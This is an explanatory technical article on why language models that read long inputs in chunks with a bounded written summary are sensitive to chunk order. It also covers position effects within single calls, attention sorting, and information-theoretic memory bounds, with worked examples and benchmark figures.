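# Order sensitivity in language models that read long inputs chunk by chunk

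## What does it mean for a model to read a long input in chunks?

A large language model takes in text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word, and produces a continuation. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. One way to process a longer text is to cut it into chunks that each fit in a single call and feed them to the model one after another. After each chunk, the model writes a short summary of what it has read so far. The next call includes that summary and the next chunk, but none of the earlier text itself.

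A system that works like this is a sequential reader. The summary is its bounded memory, a text of limited length that contains everything the system keeps from earlier chunks. Each new summary has to fit new material into the same space, so the system usually has to drop some information. The final summary, and therefore the answer, can depend on the order of the chunks.

### Why split a long text at all

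Context windows have grown from about 2,048 tokens in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), to 1,050,000 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists windows of a million tokens for several Claude models and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. A million tokens is therefore about 2,500 pages, so most single documents now fit. Developers used to get around small windows by summarising earlier text or by retrieval, which means selecting a few passages similar to the question and giving the model only those. Google Cloud's *Long context* now recommends starting by putting all the tokens into the window, though the older techniques remain useful in some cases.

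Some inputs still do not fit in a model's context window, such as a large company's archive or the log of a software agent that has been running for weeks. For inputs that do fit, the reasons to split them are cost and quality.

Long inputs take a lot of computation because a standard model uses attention, an operation that compares each token with every token before it. Doubling the input roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The intermediate results that the model stores while writing also grow, but only in proportion to the length. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveys designs that reduce these demands. Some compare each token with only part of the earlier text. Others compress the earlier text into an internal state of fixed size, from which the model can no longer look up individual tokens. That state is a limited memory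 made of numbers inside the model, whereas the bounded memory of a sequential reader is ordinary written text that a person can open and check.

A model can use a text badly even when the text fits in its window. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Accuracy fell with length, except for an apparent gain by one very weak model, which the study attributes to noise. Llama 3.1 70B lost 27.7 percentage points. Newer models are much better at finding a fact in a long text. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) found that leading 2026 models scored near the maximum on such recall tasks at 512,000 tokens. But the same models often did no better than naive baselines when they had to follow a long series of changes, such as tracking balls hidden under cups that are swapped many times. Among a selection of models,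 scores on the benchmark dropped by up to 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. The quality argument for shorter reads therefore depends less on finding one fact than it did a few years ago, and more on combining many pieces of information.

Something close to sequential reading also happens in everyday use. Anthropic explains that when a long conversation with Claude nears the limit of the context window, the system summarises the earlier messages to make room. Unlike a purely sequential reader, Claude can still consult the full history later, because the system keeps it.

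### The procedure

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Agents*, described the design that serves as the model case. Chain-of-Agents needs no training and consists entirely of ordinary calls to a language model:

1. A program splits the source text into N chunks.
2. The memory starts out empty.
3. A "worker" call receives the question, one chunk and the previous memory, and writes a new memory. A fresh worker does the same with the next chunk, until the chunks run out.
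4. A "manager" call receives the question and the last memory, and writes the answer. It never sees the source text.

In symbols, with q for the question, x_i for the chunk that the model reads at step i, and M_i for the memory after that step:

M_i = F(M_(i−1), x_i, q)

answer = G(M_N, q)

F updates the memory, G produces the answer, and M_0 is the empty memory. In the original design, the chunks arrive in document order, the order in which they appear in the source. If the order changes, x_1 is still the chunk that arrives first.

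The worker's prompt begins with the chunk, followed by the summary of the earlier text and then the question. Its instructions are to write one summary covering both the chunk and the old summary, and to include evidence for an answer, because others will later use the summary to answer the question. The manager's prompt contains the task instructions, a note that a summary replaces the source because the source was too long, and a request for an answer based on that summary. Neither prompt defines evidence, so each worker has to select the facts that may matter without having seen the later chunks.

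The memory limit varies a good deal between set-ups. Zhang and colleagues mostly used a window of about 8,000 tokens and capped each output at 1,024 (2,048 for one model). Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Chow-Liu Ordering for Long-Context Reasoning in Chain-of-Agents*, reused the same prompts with chunks of 8,000 tokens and allowed another 8,000 for the memory. They also point out that, under the second equation, evidence from the text that is missing from M_N cannot influence the answer. The model may still answer correctly from what it learned in training, particularly when the questions concern Wikipedia articles or famous novels.

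In one run that Zhang and colleagues print in full, the question asks which celestial body was the primary destination of the space missions that Gary L. Bennett took part in. The first worker's summary lists Bennett's missions, Voyager, Galileo and Ulysses, but doesn't answer the question. The second worker keeps the missions and adds the names of two awards. The third reads a passage about Ulysses and writes that the probe explored the polar regions of the Sun. The manager then correctly answers "Sun". By then the memory no longer includes the awards. They weren't needed to answer the question, but a needed fact can be lost in the same way.

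When Zhang and colleagues let the last worker answer instead of the manager, scores fell on every dataset they tested, even though the last worker had already read everything the manager would read. On one set of multi-hop questions, the score fell from 37.09 to 26.79. Giving the manager the summaries from all the workers also hurt performance, which they attribute to conflicts between the summaries.

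### What chunking costs and saves

*Chain of Agents* estimates the compute needed to read an input by counting attention comparisons. When a model reads n tokens in a single call, the first token involves one comparison, the second two, and so on up to n, for a total of n(n+1)/2, which is on the order of n². A sequential reader with a window of k tokens makes about n/k calls with k(k+1)/2 comparisons each, for a total on the order of nk. For 80,000 tokens and a window of 8,000, the single read needs about 3.2 billion comparisons, and the ten short reads need about 320 million in total.

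The tenfold saving is a best case because it leaves out the memory that each worker has to read along with its chunk. With the sizes that Gupta and colleagues use, a call can take in 16,000 tokens, which means about 128 million comparisons per call and 1.28 billion for all ten. This reduces the saving to a factor of two and a half, though it still grows with the length of the input. The calls also have to run one after another, since each worker needs the previous worker's summary, and the saving is smaller in models whose attention requires less computation.

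Customers pay by the token, and reading in chunks can cost them more than a single read. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and doubles the input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens. A single read of a million tokens therefore costs $20 in input. Reading the same text in 125 chunks of 8,000 tokens costs $10, plus the price of writing each memory and reading it back. That adds $7.50 if each memory is 1,000 tokens long and $60 if each is 8,000, for totals of $17.50 and $70.

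### A question that needs two facts

An invented example shows how the order of chunks can matter. Suppose the question is "In which town was the designer of the Varn Bridge born?" This is a multi-hop question, meaning that a reader must combine facts from different places to answer it. The text has three chunks. A chapter on bridges credits the Varn Bridge to Marta Oss and three other bridges to three other engineers. A chapter of local history covers the Varn Bridge's opening in 1911 and its closure by a storm in 1954. A register of engineers lists four birthplaces, including Tervik for Marta Oss. The memory has room for two short sentences.

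| Step | Bridges, history, register | Register, history, bridges |
|---|---|---|
| Memory after chunk 1 | Marta Oss designed the Varn Bridge. | Ole Brandt was born in Sund. Ida Krog was born in Lom. |
| Memory after chunk 2 | Marta Oss designed the Varn Bridge. It opened in 1911. | The Varn Bridge opened in 1911. A storm closed it in 1954. |
| Memory after chunk 3 | Marta Oss designed the Varn Bridge. Oss was born in Tervik. | Marta Oss designed the Varn Bridge. It opened in 1911. |
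| Answer | Tervik | No birthplace in memory |

In the left-hand column, the worker that reads the register already has the name to look for. In the right-hand column, the register comes first, before anything connects Marta Oss to the bridge. Her birthplace is latent evidence, a fact whose relevance becomes clear only after a later passage. The first worker finds four birthplaces but has room for only two, and it has no basis for choosing between the engineers. It could have kept Oss's birthplace by chance. A memory with room for all four would have kept it without luck, provided the history chapter did not then displace them.

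The left-hand order is better only for this question. If the question were which bridge the engineer born in Tervik designed, it would be more useful to read the register first, because the bridges chapter names four designers without indicating which one the question is about.

### Position and order are separate matters

The line about Marta Oss was in the same place within the register in both runs, and only the point at which the model read the register changed. A resulting difference in accuracy is a chunk-order effect, which occurs when a sequential reader does better or worse because it receives the same chunks in a different order. A position effect arises within a single model call, when accuracy depends on whether the same evidence is near the beginning, middle or end of the input. A model that reads everything at once can therefore show position effects even though it has no written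 memory from which facts could be lost.

Zhang and colleagues tested for both effects. In one experiment, they used 500 questions and varied the position of the document containing the answer. In another, they had the workers read the chunks from last to first or in random order, and found that scores changed. For a model that reads everything in one call, the first experiment isolates position. For Chain-of-Agents, it mixes the two effects, because moving the document can change both its place within a chunk and which chunk it falls in. A clean test of chunk order keeps the chunk boundaries, prompts and memory limit fixed and rearranges only whole chunks. Even then, there can be position effects within each worker call, where the chunk always comes before the old summary.

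Such a test is also valid only if the right answer stays the same when the chunks are reordered. This is true of the Varn Bridge example but not of the cup game, where a different order of swaps puts the balls in different places. Novels fall in between, because reordering the chunks doesn't change the events, but a chunk that opens with "she" or "the next morning" is harder to follow without the chunk before it.

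### The question sets and their scores

Experiments on chunk order draw repeatedly on a handful of question sets.

- **HotpotQA** asks multi-hop questions over passages from Wikipedia.
- **MuSiQue** is a harder multi-hop set, with more facts to join per question, more misleading passages and some questions that have no answer.
- **2WikiMultiHopQA**, which Xanh Ho and colleagues published in 2020, also asks multi-hop questions over Wikipedia.
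- **NarrativeQA** asks about entire books and film scripts.
- **InfiniteBench** includes questions about whole English-language books, some with free answers and some multiple-choice.

These datasets differ greatly in how many times a model has to rewrite its memory. In the versions that Zhang and colleagues used, with windows of about 8,000 tokens, an input took an average of 2.35 workers for HotpotQA, 2.88 for MuSiQue and 12.45 for NarrativeQA. Gupta and colleagues kept only the NarrativeQA questions with texts longer than 256,000 tokens, which means at least 32 updates with chunks of 8,000. A text of three chunks has only six possible orders, and a fact in its first chunk has to stay in memory through only two further updates.

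Scores usually run from 0 to 100. Exact match counts the replies that agree with the reference answer, or the correct choices in a multiple-choice set. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the reference is "Tervik" and the reply is "born in Tervik", precision is one third, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5, or 50 points, while exact match is 0. Long or reworded replies lose points on word overlap even when they are right, so Gupta and colleagues score free answers with Ragas, a toolkit that uses a language model as the judge. They measure answer relevance, which is how well a reply addresses the question. This is a looser test than whether the reply is true, so a five-point gain in answer relevance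 is not equivalent to a five-point gain in F1.

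## How much does position matter when a model reads everything at once?

Models in 2023 often missed a fact in a long input simply because it was in the middle. Zhang, Sun and colleagues proposed Chain-of-Agents partly to avoid this problem, since no fact in a short chunk is far from the beginning or the end. How much this helps depends on how large position effects still are, and they have changed a good deal in three years.

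### The 2023 experiment

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *Lost in the Middle*. They used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that a Wikipedia paragraph could answer. Each prompt contained 10, 20 or 30 passages of at most 100 tokens, followed by the question. Only one passage contained the answer. The others were distractors that a search system had picked because they resembled the question. The researchers moved the passage with the answer from the start of the list towards the end and counted a reply as correct if it included an accepted answer.

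Accuracy was highest when the passage containing the answer came first or last and lowest in between, forming a U-shaped curve. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the gap could exceed 20 percentage points. It scored 88.3% when given only the passage containing the answer and 56.1% when given no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in a bad position, it did worse than with no passages at all. A larger context window didn't help. The 4,000-token and 16,000-token versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo had almost identical curves on inputs that fitted both.

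In a simpler task without natural language, the prompt listed pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the partner of one of them. Claude 1.3 did this almost perfectly, but with 300 pairs, the accuracy of the 16,000-token GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% at the worst position. Putting the request before the list as well as after it raised that accuracy to 100%. The same change barely affected the results with Wikipedia passages, so models probably don't fail the two tasks for quite the same reason.

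Not all models showed the U shape. Liu and colleagues found it in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 (parameters are the numbers a model learns in training), but the 7-billion version favoured only late text. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models mostly did best with text near the end. On long inputs, they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start.

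### Moving the evidence in 2026

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 20-document test on newer models, with 500 questions per language and five positions for the answering document. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the very small Qwen3-1.7B. Most of the accuracy curves still dip slightly in the middle, but a two-point gap is hard to tell from noise. An accuracy score on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points, and taking the best and worst of five positions exaggerates chance differences. Using the same questions at every position removes only some of that noise.

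The fall from 20 points to 2 can't all be attributed to better models. Li and colleagues drew the other 19 documents at random from the dataset, and random documents are easier to rule out than the passages in the 2023 experiment, which a search system had returned as relevant.

Two DeepSeek models had flatter curves in thinking mode, in which a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Among 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking, the model in ordinary mode had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38.4% of cases and had missed the most relevant document in 27.7%. The remaining cases had no clear explanation.

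A model that is robust to position on one kind of input may not be on another. DeepSeek-V4's gap was 6.2 points in Arabic. In a separate multiple-choice experiment, Li and colleagues moved the correct answer among options A to D and asked the models to reason step by step. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

The effect of position also varies by model. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) placed facts at different depths in long inputs and found almost no position effect for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 when the model only had to extract a fact. GPT-5 mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% when the fact was exactly halfway through. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy followed a clear U-shaped curve, and on questions that required an inference it fell to nearly 50% in the middle.

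### Moving the task itself

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects, but it moves the question, whereas the tests above move only the evidence. A school maths problem is either at the end of the prompt, just before the model's reply, or in the middle, with filler text on both sides. The filler is similar maths problems with worked solutions, similar problems without solutions, or neutral prose from Wikipedia and news articles. The study tested nine models at 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, with 50 problems in each condition.

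The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moves from the end to the middle of a 64,000-token prompt. The last four models are newer releases, which the researchers did not test with neutral prose.

| Model | Solved problems as filler | Unsolved problems as filler | Neutral prose as filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
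| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 0 | −22 | −2 |
| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −54 | – |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −50 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −18 | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −34 | – |

When surrounded by solved problems, MiMo-v2-Flash, a model from Xiaomi, solved 96% of the problems placed at the end of the input and 8% of those in the middle. Three of the four newer models had almost no drop with solved problems as filler, but all four had large drops with unsolved ones. Thinking mode was on for every newer model except GLM-5.1 and did not evidently prevent these drops, which limits how far the flatter curves in Li and colleagues' document test generalise.

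Placing the target problem in the middle did little harm by itself to most of the models. With neutral prose as filler, only Qwen had a statistically clear drop. The harm came mainly when the filler contained other maths problems. Among the first five models, 76% of the wrong answers at the middle position matched the correct answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% at the end, where many matches between small whole numbers would be coincidental. With solved problems as filler at 8,000 tokens, every wrong answer from Qwen matched the answer to the last filler problem. Qwen apparently solved the wrong problem rather than failing to find a fact. Zhang, Huang and colleagues accept that interference from question-like text may be a narrower description of what they measured.

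Another experiment added a second copy of the problem. At 8,000 tokens, a copy at the end brought all nine models to within four points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. A second copy in the middle helped unevenly, raising Kimi k2.5 from 40% to 92% but leaving Qwen at 4%. At 64,000 tokens, the copy at the end fully restored accuracy for only two of the four models tested, while Qwen and GLM-4.7-FlashX remained 10 and 12 points short. The experiment shows that the models could solve these problems, but not that they had become better at using the middle of the prompt, because a model with a copy at the end can ignore the one in the middle.

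With 50 problems per condition, the margin of error can reach 14 points either way, so only the large drops are reliable. DeepSeek-V3.2's middle score with unsolved filler was 76% on one random draw and 90% on another. The drops also don't always grow with length. With unsolved filler, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 32 points at 8,000 tokens but 18 at 64,000. On a set of science questions, all nine models scored 6 to 40 points lower in the middle at 8,000 tokens, though only Qwen's drop was statistically significant.

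Chain-of-Agents largely avoids this failure because the question comes after the chunk in each worker's prompt. The tests that move evidence more closely match what happens inside a worker call.

### What the multi-needle scores measure

Few results for the newest models are broken down by position. Zhang, Huang and colleagues looked at the official results for four recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, and found that none of the main results tables included any of seven well-known families of long-input benchmarks. Two other tests are often used as proxies for long-input ability, and both require a model to use several scattered pieces of text. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes both. In MRCR v2, the user makes the same request several times during a long conversation, and the model has to reproduce one particular reply. In GraphWalks, the model gets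 a long list of links between the nodes of a network and has to follow them outwards from a starting node (breadth-first search) and name the nodes it reaches.

On the breadth-first part of GraphWalks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens and 79.4 on inputs of up to a million, according to Agentpedia's summary of Anthropic's own figures. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. jc-aiwiki gives the same million-token scores. Arjmandi ran 50 long GraphWalks items of up to 200,000 tokens and obtained scores of about 70 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67 for GPT-5.5, also out of 100. The runs used different items, so their scores are not directly comparable.

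Neither test isolates position. A GraphWalks answer depends on many links scattered through the list, so there is no single piece of evidence to move. MRCR v2 records where the requested reply is, so a researcher could group results by position, but the usual score averages over all items. A low score could be due to the length of the input, the difficulty of the task or the position of the evidence.

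Arjmandi's main experiment helps separate these explanations. When he deleted the middle three quarters of each GraphWalks prompt, all four models' scores fell by 35 to 43 points. But the deletion usually removed links the answer depended on, so the drop reflected missing evidence. He then cut the same amount of text while keeping every relevant link. Opus 4.7 went from 70 to 66, GPT-5.5 went from 66 to 70, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed. If irrelevant text had been hiding the links, removing it should have helped. These three models probably lose most of their points on GraphWalks at this length because of the search itself.

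MRCR v2 shows the same contrast. Deleting the middle lowered Opus 4.7's score by about 57 points. Deleting only distractors lowered it by 6, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Why a model might favour the ends

Position matters partly because of how a model passes information along a text. In each of the model's many layers, attention updates a token's internal state by taking a weighted average over that token and the tokens before it. A rule called the causal mask excludes later tokens. The model predicts the next word from the final token's state, so text can affect the prediction only if its information reaches that token.

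Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, works out what this arrangement does before any training. The weights are random, so no token has learned to prefer another, and the average is roughly equal. Token i gives a weight of 1/i to itself and to each earlier token. The influence of each token on the last one is then easy to calculate for a text of just four tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
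|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of averaging | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two layers of averaging | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Two layers, half averaging and half carried over | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

With one layer, all four tokens count equally. With two, the last token takes an average of states that are already averages. Token 1 contributed to all four of those states and token 4 only to its own, so early text gains influence. For a long text and H layers, the influence at position x, measured as a fraction of the text from its start, is

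(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

which grows without limit as x approaches zero.

The last row of the table adds residual connections, which carry each token's old state forward and add it to the result of the averaging. If α is the share that comes from averaging, M is the table of averaging weights and I leaves every state unchanged, one layer becomes

N = (1 − α)I + αM

and the influence of each token after H layers is the bottom row of N^H. The example uses α = 0.5 and H = 2. The final token now has a direct route to the output that doesn't pass through any averaging, and the result is a U.

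Another proposed cause is distance decay. Many models represent position with rotary embeddings, which rotate the vectors that attention compares. The angle of rotation depends on each token's place in the text, and this tends to weaken attention between distant tokens. Since the model writes its answer at the end of the prompt, the decay favours late text. Chowdhury shows that the decay can't explain the shape in an untrained model, because randomly oriented vectors remain randomly oriented after a rotation.

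To check the theory, he measured how strongly a small change to each input token altered the final state of an untrained Qwen2 model with 24 layers and half a billion parameters. On inputs of 2,048 tokens, the ranking of positions by influence matched the prediction with a correlation of 0.99, and removing the rotary embeddings made almost no difference. Untrained GPT-2 models also had the U shape. These results are good evidence that the shape exists before training in these small models.

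### What the theory leaves open about trained models

Chowdhury points out that the measurements concern influence, not accuracy. When he compared the untrained Qwen2 model with its trained version, the U-shaped pattern persisted, and the ratio between the most and least influential positions rose from about 100 to about 1,000. He concludes that the architecture makes retrieval from the middle "structurally hostile" under standard training. The accuracy figures for larger models give that description little support. In Li and colleagues' English document test, the Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters or more had gaps of only 2.3 to 2.8 points, although they also have causal masks and residual connections. Training can teach a model which tokens to attend to, which the calculation for random weights leaves out.

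The theory also doesn't explain the advantage of late documents well. Before training, the residual route favours only the last token, which in the 2023 prompts belonged to the instruction to answer, not to a passage. In the trained Qwen2 model, the advantage covered the final 10 to 15% of the text, so the part of the curve that would help a late document came from training. Distance decay could have contributed during training, and the test on untrained models can't rule that out.

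Some early results suggest that training also contributes to the position effect. Liu and colleagues tested Flan-UL2, an encoder-decoder model that reads its input without a causal mask. On inputs no longer than those it had seen in training, its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points across positions, as one would expect if the mask caused the effect. On longer inputs, the U-shaped curve appeared even without the mask.

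*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured how much each position contributed to the next-word predictions of four trained models, layer by layer. The weight on recent words grew steadily with depth, while the extra weight on the first words was slight and faded after the early layers. Some of that growth is unavoidable, because the prediction is read from the last position and all of the final layer's weight must fall there. The windows were only 10 words long, or 50 in a further check, where a dip in the middle became more visible. The advantage for early text varied between models and was consistently weak in one of them, Phi-2, so the pattern in a trained model can't be inferred from the architecture alone.

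The most direct evidence that training can change the pattern came two years before the theory. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) started from the idea that ordinary training doesn't teach a model that any position may matter. The researchers wrote questions whose answers depended on short segments of about 128 tokens, placed those segments inside texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these examples. The model largely overcame the loss in the middle.

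### Distractors benefit from good positions too

Most of these tests move one useful passage around a prompt, but a real retrieval system returns several passages, some of them misleading. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) studied how position affects the misleading ones. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved passages.) They scored each irrelevant passage by the probability that a model, given only that passage, would attempt an answer instead of declining. They called a passage a hard distractor if it scored above 0.8.

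With five passages, one relevant and the rest only weakly distracting, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy was 80.8% with the relevant passage first, 79.0% with it second and 82.7% with it last. Across the models tested, position made a difference of up to five points. But hard distractors also had a larger distracting effect at the beginning or end (36–44%) than in the middle (28–34%).

The two effects largely cancelled out in a realistic pipeline. For more than 60% of questions, the stronger search systems returned at least one hard distractor in their top ten results, often near the top alongside the relevant passages. Any rule that moves high-ranked passages to favourable positions therefore moves some misleading ones there too. Cuconasu and colleagues compared five ways of arranging the top five passages. Qwen's accuracy was 71.0% in random order and 71.7% in the order designed to put probable answers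 in the best positions. No arrangement differed significantly from random order for any of the four models, which had 3 to 70 billion parameters.

The prompts contained at most ten passages, and each question needed a single fact, so the result may not carry over to long inputs or multi-hop questions. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) used multi-hop questions from MuSiQue, also with five passages, and found that placing the relevant ones near the end improved answers when distractors were present. The two results may be compatible. MuSiQue labels the passages that support each answer, so an experimenter can move exactly those, whereas a working system has to estimate relevance from its search ranking. Placement helps only if the system can already identify the relevant passages.

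### Sorting documents by attention

Attention sorting tries to identify the relevant documents from the model's own attention. Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer introduced the method in 2023 for models that favour text near the end of the input. The model begins to answer, and a program adds up the attention that the first output token gives to each document. The program sorts the documents so that those with the most attention come last, and the model starts again. Several rounds can gradually move a relevant document towards the end.

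Repeated rounds take a lot of computation, so Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tested whether one round could be enough if a program first corrected for position. Documents near the end may receive extra attention merely because of where they are. Most documents in the prompt are irrelevant, so their attention scores give an estimate of the extra attention at each position. Before sorting, the program subtracted this estimate from each document's score or divided the score by it, depending on the model.

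The researchers tested two 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama 2 generation on 600 questions each. Each prompt was about 28,000 tokens long and contained roughly 166 documents, only one of which was relevant. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.83 | 35.83 |
| One round | 94.83 | 47.17 |
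| One round with correction | 94.83 | 55.83 |
| Five rounds | 95.50 | 70.67 |

The correction could add little with the LLaMA model, because a single ordinary round already put the relevant document at position 165 of 166 on average. With the YaRN model, which is strongly biased toward late text, the correction gained 8.7 points but closed only 37% of the gap between one round and five. Even this result probably overstates the benefit, because Tang and colleagues chose the correction's settings on the same questions they used to evaluate it.

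They did not measure why the extra rounds helped. One possibility is that the correction can only adjust the scores from the first reading. If the model barely attended to the relevant document because it was far from the end, its score contains little sign of relevance for the correction to recover. Another round lets the model read the document again in a better position, so the new score can better reflect its relevance.

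## Why does a limited memory make order matter?

Attention sorting can repair a bad arrangement because every document is still in the prompt when the model starts again. A sequential reader can't go back to earlier chunks, so its result depends heavily on how much information each worker has when it selects what to keep, which is determined by the order of the chunks.

Computer scientists studied this kind of problem long before language models existed. They treat the memory as b bits, which can be in 2^b states. If two inputs produce the same state, the reader can't tell them apart from then on. A task that requires the reader to distinguish many inputs therefore needs a large memory, and in simple cases they can calculate how large it must be for each order.

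### When order makes no difference

A reader can count the storms in a long chronicle by keeping one number and adding each chunk's storms to it. The total is the same whatever order the chunks come in. Finding the worst storm is just as easy, because the reader only has to remember the worst one so far. *A Tight Lower Bound for Comparison-Based Quantile Summaries* (2019) describes sums, averages and counts as "trivial with a constant memory".

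In these tasks, the memory update F has a special property. For any memory M and any two chunks x and y,

F(F(M, x), y) = F(F(M, y), x)

Swapping two neighbouring chunks leaves the memory unchanged, and a series of such swaps can produce any order, so the final memory is the same whatever the order. This property isn't enough by itself, since a reader that always wrote an empty memory would also have it. The running total must also contain everything the answer needs. A count does, because nothing in a later chunk can make an earlier detail necessary again.

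A small record can be enough even when the right answer depends on the order. To know whether a door is locked, a reader only has to remember whether someone last locked or unlocked it.

Running totals stop working when a later chunk determines which earlier details matter.

### Comparing two lists

Suppose the question is "Which suspended supplier received a payment last year?" One chunk lists the 1,000 suppliers that received payments, and another lists the 10 suspended suppliers. Each supplier has a 20-bit identification number, which allows for about a million suppliers.

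If the payments come first, the reader has to remember all 1,000 suppliers, because any of them could be on the suspension list. If the suspensions come first, it only has to remember 10 suppliers and check each payment against them. The question and the correct answer are the same in both cases.

| | Payments first | Suspensions first |
|---|---|---|
| Items to remember | 1,000 | 10 |
| Memory as a plain list | 20,000 bits | 200 bits |
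| Smallest memory that is always right | about 11,500 bits | about 180 bits |

The last row applies to any encoding. Suppose two different payment lists produced the same memory. If a supplier on only one of the lists later turned out to be the only suspended supplier on either, the reader would give the same answer in both cases, and one answer would be wrong. A reader that is never wrong therefore needs a separate memory state for every possible first list. The figures in the last row are the base-2 logarithms of the number of possible lists.

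This is a version of set disjointness, the problem of deciding whether two sets have any item in common. *Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) used it to explain why recurrent language models, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size internal state, are sensitive to order. The size of the set that comes first determines how much memory a single reading requires.

The general bounds use the symbol Ω, which means "at least in proportion to". With |A| and |B| for the sizes of the sets:

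- A reader that goes through the input once and has to cope with either order needs Ω(max(|A|, |B|)) bits.
- A reader that goes through the input p times needs Ω(min(|A|, |B|) / p) bits.

The second bound comes from imagining two people who each hold one set and pass the memory back and forth. An older theorem shows that, to find out whether the sets overlap, they must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to the size of the smaller set. With p readings, the memory changes hands about 2p times, so at some point it must hold at least about 1/(2p) of those bits.

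If the input is read twice, the reader needs only enough memory to store the smaller set. When the payments come first, the reader does not store them. It stores the 10 suspended suppliers and checks the payments against them on the second reading. If it knows the total length, it can tell which list is shorter from where the first one ends. Arora and colleagues also found that repeating the prompt improved the answers of existing recurrent models.

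Researchers tested the effect of order by training small models to find the common item in two sets. Each set had between 1 and 1,024 items from a vocabulary of 2,048. The models used a recurrent design called Based, and the researchers varied the size of their internal state. Accuracy was higher when the shorter set came first, and the gap between the two orders tended to be larger in models with smaller states. A version that could process the whole input before compressing it was less sensitive to order, and it did better than the ordinary version when the longer set came first. The researchers plotted the best of six training runs at each state size, so the results don't show how a typical run performs.

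The experiment supports the theory for states made of numbers. A written memory has the same limit in principle, but a language model that writes summaries may fail well before reaching that limit.

### A detail that matters only later

In the supplier example, the reader needs a long list because any item on it might match. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preview-Guided Memory*, analyse a simpler, abstract form of latent evidence, in which the reader needs only one item but doesn't yet know which.

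The first chunk contains d random bits, X_1 to X_d, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The second chunk contains an index Z, a random number from 1 to d. The question, which the reader knows from the start, is "What is the value of bit number Z?" After the first chunk, the reader keeps a memory W of at most b bits and can't look at the original bits again. If its average error rate is e, then

b ≥ d(1 − h2(e))

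where

h2(e) = −e log2(e) − (1 − e) log2(1 − e)

The binary entropy function h2 measures, in bits, how uncertain an event with probability e is. It is 0 when e is 0, because the event is certain not to happen, and 1 when e is 0.5, as with a fair coin.

The bound follows in five steps:

1. The first chunk contains d bits of uncertainty, and a memory of b bits can remove at most b of them. Someone who sees only W still has at least d − b bits of uncertainty about the chunk.
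2. The uncertainty about the whole chunk is at most the sum of the uncertainties about its individual bits.
3. Let e_j be the probability that the reader's best guess at bit j is wrong. Anyone who has W can work out the guess, so the only remaining doubt about bit j is whether the guess is wrong. That doubt is at most h2(e_j).
4. Every index is equally likely, so e is the average of all the e_j. The curve of h2 bends downwards, which means that the average of the h2(e_j) is at most h2(e). The sum in step 2 is therefore at most d × h2(e).
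5. Combining these steps gives d − b ≤ d × h2(e), which rearranges to the bound.

For 100 bits and an error rate of 10%, the memory needs at least 100 × (1 − h2(0.1)), or about 53 bits, since h2(0.1) is about 0.469. Perfect accuracy requires all 100 bits, and an error rate of 25% still requires about 19. The minimum reaches zero only at an error rate of 50%, which is random guessing.

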